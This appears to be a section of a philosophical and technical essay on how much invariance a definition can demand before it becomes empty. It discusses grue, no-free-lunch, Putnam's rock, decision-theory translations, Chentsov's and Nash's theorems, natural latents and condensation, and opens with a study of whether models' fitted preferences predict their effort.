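Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a task in which a model could act on its preference only by working harder. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for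 the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

This doesn't show that the preferences are unreal. A conscientious translator may care which charity receives a donation and still work equally hard for either one, and developers train models to do good work whatever the subject. But the models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so the stakes could affect their work. For these seven models, the fitted utilities predict answers to forced choices very well, but they haven't been shown to predict effort.

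## How much invariance can be demanded before a definition becomes empty?

Rewording a question shouldn't change what a model prefers, and neither should relabelling the options. Each further requirement like these removes another arbitrary choice, but a definition whose results must stay the same under every re-encoding can't distinguish anything. Suppose a definition labels each of a million functions simple or complex, and the labels must stay the same however we shuffle the functions. For any two functions, some shuffle turns one into the other, so all of them must get the same label.

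A definition can also become empty because it requires only that *some* encoding reveal the property it defines. The more encodings such a definition allows, the more things satisfy it, and a triviality result is a proof that everything does.

### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman called an object *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain date, say 2100, or blue and not observed before then. *Bleen* is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. They differ in what they predict about emeralds first observed in 2100 or later.

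We can't reject "grue" just because its definition contains a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also need a date to define green, as "grue if observed before 2100, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions. That favours "green", but only because of the history of our language.

Being fair to both vocabularies doesn't work. People often assume that the order in which they observe things makes no difference to the probabilities. Take three emeralds, two observed before 2100 and one after:

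1. If order is irrelevant to green and blue, the third emerald is as likely as the second to match the first in colour.
2. If order is irrelevant to grue and bleen, the third is also as likely as the second to match the first in that vocabulary. For the second emerald, this again means having the same colour as the first. For the third, it means having the other colour.
3. The third emerald is therefore as likely to differ from the first in colour as to match it, so both chances are 1/2.

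If the supply of emeralds is unlimited, it follows that the probability that the next one is green stays at 1/2, however many green ones have been seen. Someone who treats order as irrelevant only for green and blue can learn. If they start by treating every proportion of green emeralds as equally likely, then after ten green ones in a row they give a probability of 11/12 that the next one is green.

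### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 extends this to every possible relabelling. A learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and predicts the rest. Every learner does equally well on the unseen inputs when we average over all possible labellings. For example, three unseen emeralds, each either green or blue, have eight possible colourings. A learner that always predicts "green" gets 1.5 right on average, and so does one that always predicts "blue". This is because a learner that is right about an emerald in one colouring is wrong about it in the colouring that differs only in that emerald.

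Swapping the two labels on a single input is a re-encoding. The only prior that stays the same under all such swaps gives every labelling equal probability, and with that prior the labels seen so far carry no information about the others. Real learners, such as the network that learned to add four-digit numbers, do better. The theorem doesn't rule out such success, but it implies that a learner's advantage comes from treating some labellings as more likely than others.

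### Does a rock run every program?

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, examines a triviality argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B, and his argument that an ordinary rock implements it between 12:00 and 12:07 runs as follows:

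1. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Divide the states it passes through into seven groups, one for each minute.
3. Let the first, third, fifth and seventh groups stand for A, and the others for B.
4. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

The same trick works for any automaton without inputs. If having a mind is a matter of running the right program, rocks have minds.

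Chalmers argues that an implementation has to follow the automaton's transitions in circumstances that didn't arise as well as in those that did. If something had disturbed the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam's mapping doesn't match to any state of the automaton. The mapping also leaves out any states that the automaton could have been in but never reached. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude them.

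This requirement is weaker than it looks. Chalmers shows that any object containing a clock (a part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays where someone sets it) implements every automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but the requirement still allows trivial implementations. For example, a device that always outputs 0, if given a dial and a record of all its inputs, implements an automaton that works out whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

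Chalmers's solution is to describe computations by automata whose states have several parts, and to require a separate physical region for each part. A false implementation would then have to record the whole previous state in every part. With three parts, each record triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as long, so no realistic system could do this. Chalmers concedes that such a system is logically possible and shouldn't count as an implementation. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move variables around in memory.

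The theorem that every network matches every algorithm, if researchers may use any invertible map, has the same structure, and the remedy there was also to restrict the maps. But how a system would behave in other circumstances may not matter for every purpose. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running its program. Chalmers himself mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of the brain would change how the brain would respond to some events that never occur, but it is hard to believe that this could remove a person's experience. Behaviour in other circumstances does matter to an engineer who wants to predict or control a system.

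### Two calculators

Decision theorists face a related problem when they ask whether two systems run the same algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome, given that other systems may implement the same function. If the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it should cooperate, because both will make the same choice.

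MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to the theory using two calculators. The second, from a foreign country, works like the first except that it prints a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. For 2 + 2, it prints −4. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator adds the numbers and negates the result. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and therefore no fact about what functional decision theory recommends.

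Abram Demski, replying below the critique, calls this a big challenge but thinks everyone needs such facts anyway. If suffering is a kind of computation, for instance, whether an animal is suffering depends on which computation its brain is running. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives up on defining "the same algorithm". The essay's agent looks for a translation φ that connects its own decision function *f* to some process *g* in the world:

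φ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(φ(*x*)).

This has the same form as the covariance check in physics. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs.

A translation is more useful to the agent than a verdict of "same" or "different". Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A referee reads each player's printed answer and awards the points:

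| The agent's opponent | Points if the agent cooperates | Points if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 3 | 1 |
| A copy that prints the opposite word, which the referee knows | 3 | 1 |
| A copy that prints the opposite word, which the referee takes literally | 0 | 5 |

The agent should cooperate in the first two cases and defect in the third. It doesn't have to decide whether the third opponent runs "the same algorithm", because the referee's response to each printed word determines how the opponent's output affects the score.

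MacAskill also worries that there are too many translations. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to assume that its choice affected the economy. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that a translation counts only if the agent can construct it, test it and gain by acting on it, and that nobody has proposed one for the economy. A mapping like Putnam's, built afterwards from what the economy actually did, would fail because it implies nothing about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. But testing can't rule out that two processes agree on every input anyone tries and then diverge, as "green" and "grue" do in 2100. The essay also accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find translations will make different decisions.

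### Chentsov's theorem

Requiring invariance under a well-chosen class of re-encodings can narrow the possible definitions to one. In 1972 Nikolai Chentsov proved such a result about distances between probability distributions. Suppose a weather forecaster uses a fair coin, unrelated to the weather, to divide "rain" into "rain and heads" and "rain and tails". The new forecast contains no more information about the weather, so dividing outcomes in fixed, known proportions shouldn't change how far apart two forecasts are.

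Chentsov considered distances built up from small steps, where the squared length of each step is a quadratic function of the changes in probability (as in Pythagoras's theorem) and varies smoothly from place to place. If small changes *dp*<sub>i</sub> are made to the probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>, the only squared length that survives all such divisions, up to a constant multiple, is

Σ *dp*<sub>i</sub>²/*p*<sub>i</sub>.

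This is the Fisher information metric. An outline of the proof for a finite number of outcomes is short:

1. If *n* outcomes are equally likely, exchanging their names makes no difference, so the squared length has to be some number *c*<sub>n</sub> times Σ *dp*<sub>i</sub>².
2. Dividing every outcome into *k* equal parts divides this sum by *k*. For the length to stay the same, *c*<sub>n</sub> has to be proportional to *n*.
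3. We can divide any distribution whose probabilities are fractions into equally likely parts. For example, 1/4 and 3/4 become four quarters. Steps 1 and 2 then give the formula, and continuity extends it to all other probabilities.

By this measure, a change from 1% to 2% is about four times as long as a change from 50% to 51%. For small changes, the squared length is about twice the relative entropy in nats, which is invariant under finer partitions, as shown earlier.

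Without the requirement about dividing outcomes, ordinary straight-line distance is allowed again, and it shrinks when someone records irrelevant coin tosses. If the length doesn't have to be quadratic, adding up the absolute changes |*dp*<sub>i</sub>| also works, because the changes in the parts of a divided outcome add up to the original change. But if we demanded more invariance, so that distances had to stay the same under every smooth stretching of the space of distributions, every distance would have to be zero, because any small step could become longer or shorter.

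### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash published a similar result about bargaining in 1950. Two people can agree on any of several outcomes or walk away with nothing agreed, and Nash asked for a rule that picks one outcome from their utilities. He required four things:

- *Efficiency.* No other outcome is better for both.
- *Symmetry.* If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
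- *Indifference to scale.* Changing the zero or the unit of either person's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- *Independence.* Removing options that the rule didn't pick doesn't change the outcome.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over having no deal. Rescaling one person's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't move the maximum. To show that no other rule works, we rescale the utilities so that no deal gives (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product gives (1, 1). No available outcome can then have a total above 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1), with a small enough chance of it, would have a larger product. We can therefore enlarge the set of options to a symmetrical one that still has no total above 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the rule must choose (1, 1) from the larger set,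 and by independence it must still choose (1, 1) when we remove the extra options.

Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing $100, Anna's utility is the number of dollars she gets, and Ben's is the square root of his. Dropping one requirement at a time makes other rules possible:

| Requirement dropped | A rule that meets the rest | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maximise the product of the gains | $33.33 |
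| Indifference to scale | Maximise the sum of the gains | $0.25 |
| Symmetry | Square Ben's gain before multiplying | $50.00 |
| Independence | Give both the same fraction of their best possible gain | $38.20 |
| Efficiency | Make no deal | $0 |

Invariance to scale prevents what happens under the second rule, where multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 raises his share from 25 cents to $25 without changing any of his preferences.

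Here too, the requirement can be made too strong. Suppose the rule had to ignore every change that preserves the order of each person's preferences. Suppose also that two people have utilities *u* and *v*, and that the available outcomes are all those where *u* + *v* is at most 1 and neither is negative. Replacing *u* by *u*² and *v* by 1 − (1 − *v*)² preserves each person's order and leaves the set of available outcomes the same, but an equal split (1/2, 1/2) becomes (1/4, 3/4). Every efficient outcome moves except the two that give one person everything, so a rule that ignored all such changes would have to choose one of those two or be inefficient.

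### Translation costs and interventions

Chentsov and Nash each started from a particular class of re-encodings. Allowing only encodings that short programs can translate into one another goes only part of the way towards choosing such a class without relying on anyone's judgement. It excludes encodings that have the answer built in, such as the Gödel numberings that make consistency provable, which no algorithm can translate into ordinary ones. But it can't favour "green" over "grue", because the translation is equally short in both directions. A short translator also doesn't guarantee safety, because a dogmatic prior needs only a few extra bits.

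Physical intervention works better for distinguishing green from grue. Suppose a green emerald is still in the ground. If someone digs it up before 2100, it is grue, and if they leave it there until later, it isn't, although it reflects the same light in both cases. A green detector needs only a colour filter, while a grue detector also needs a clock, and tampering with the clock will make it give wrong answers. Chalmers's separate regions rely on a similar idea, that each part of a system can be changed without changing the others. However, as with the two particles, anyone who says that only one thing changed has already chosen which variables to count.

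### Natural latents

Perhaps independent learners will settle on the same concepts whatever conventions they start with. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two things, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, called a *latent*. The theorem makes three assumptions:

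- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations.
- They agree on how to divide the observations into *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.
- Each agent's latent *mediates* between the two, meaning that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent for anyone who knows its value.

A latent is *redundant* if *X*<sub>1</sub> alone determines its value and *X*<sub>2</sub> alone does too. A *natural latent* is both mediating and redundant. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. One can estimate it accurately from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are nearly independent.

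If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever one he uses. Given any value of Bob's latent, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so anything calculated from *X*<sub>1</sub> is independent of anything calculated from *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice's latent can be calculated from either one, with the same result, so it is independent of itself. A quantity that is independent of itself can have only one value, so Alice's latent has one value for each value of Bob's.

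The converse is also true. Bob may use *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> itself as his latent, because each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> each determine it. Only natural latents therefore have this guarantee. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in the names of their values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

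The theorem also has an approximate version. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

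### Where the guarantee fails

Relabelling the values of *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> one to one doesn't change whether a latent is natural. Two people who make the same predictions about emeralds, but describe them in terms of green or grue, will therefore find the same natural latents. Goodman's riddle is about people who make different predictions about emeralds after 2100, and the theorem doesn't apply to them because its first assumption fails. Natural latents can help people who already agree on their predictions understand each other, but can't show whose predictions are right.

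The result also depends on how the agents divide their observations. Suppose two weather stations each record whether it rained and the result of a private coin toss, and their rain entries always agree. If *X*<sub>1</sub> is the first station's record and *X*<sub>2</sub> is the second's, rain is a natural latent. If the same data are divided so that *X*<sub>1</sub> is the pair of rain entries and *X*<sub>2</sub> is the pair of coin tosses, the two are independent and the only natural latent is a constant, so rain no longer counts as a shared concept.

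Often no exact natural latent exists. For example, two fair coins that match 90% of the time don't have one. Neither coin determines the other, so only a constant is redundant, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins usually match. Approximate natural latents are more common, but a small average error can hide a large error in rare cases. An uncertainty of 0.01 bits could mean that Bob's latent leaves one of Alice's yes-or-no concepts completely undetermined in 1% of situations. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, those might be the unfamiliar situations in which a misunderstanding does the most damage.

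Sceptics suspect that how a mind divides the world into concepts depends on its prior and details of its design. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people do understand one another, and that children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. They also point to signs that different neural networks develop similar representations. But sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations learned many different features when only the random seed changed, so convergence is not guaranteed.

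### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* has similar aims but starts from the problem of how to store information. *Condensation and Relevance* contrasts it with compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation also saves space, but sorts the information into separate pieces so that one can answer a typical question by looking up only a few.

The weather stations illustrate the idea. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, there are three bits of information: the weather and the two coin tosses. Here is how much someone has to read to answer questions about the stations' records:

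| How the records are stored | Bits read for one station | Bits read for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one file | 3 | 3 |
| One file per station | 2 | 4 |
| One file for the weather and one for each coin | 2 | 3 |

Only the third arrangement needs the minimum for both kinds of question, and its shared file contains the natural latent. *Elementary Condensation* summarises Eisenstat's main claim as roughly that data have a correct set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on them. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the theory's goals and methods to those of natural latents.

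The choice of questions matters here much as the division into *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> does for natural latents. If nobody asked about both stations at once, one file per station would work as well as the third arrangement, and a separate concept of the weather would be unnecessary. Agents with different interests may therefore store the same facts under different concepts.

### How to justify a class of re-encodings

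Researchers have justified which re-encodings they allow mainly by appealing to the purpose of the definition, the resources needed to translate between encodings, or the symmetries of the world.

The symmetries of the world give the most objective reason, because experiments can test them. Jaynes and a colleague could throw straws at a circle and check that its position made no difference. But people have to learn which symmetries hold, and every test so far took place before 2100. Someone who excludes "grue" because the laws of nature don't change on a particular date relies on the kind of generalisation that Goodman questioned.

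Measuring how much work a translation takes helps catch encodings that contain the answer, and it can be done without deciding what a definition is for. But someone has to set a limit on that work, and no single limit will suit both predictors and agents.

Purpose is the most widely applicable of the three. Grabmayr relied on it when deciding which numberings to admit. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, takes a similar approach to Putnam's problem. Even if every physical system implements every computation under some way of regarding the system, saying that it implements a particular computation can be informative relative to the way of regarding it that the context makes relevant. But someone could pick a purpose to protect a favourite result. A partial safeguard is to state the purpose before working out the verdicts, then accept every re-encoding it allows.

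An invariance requirement can be suitable for one purpose but not for another. A mediator who wants to predict what Anna and Ben will agree to can ignore the units of their utilities, because the units don't affect what either would choose. But a charity deciding which of them needs the $100 more has to compare Anna's gain with Ben's, and a rule that is invariant to scale leaves out the information needed for that comparison.
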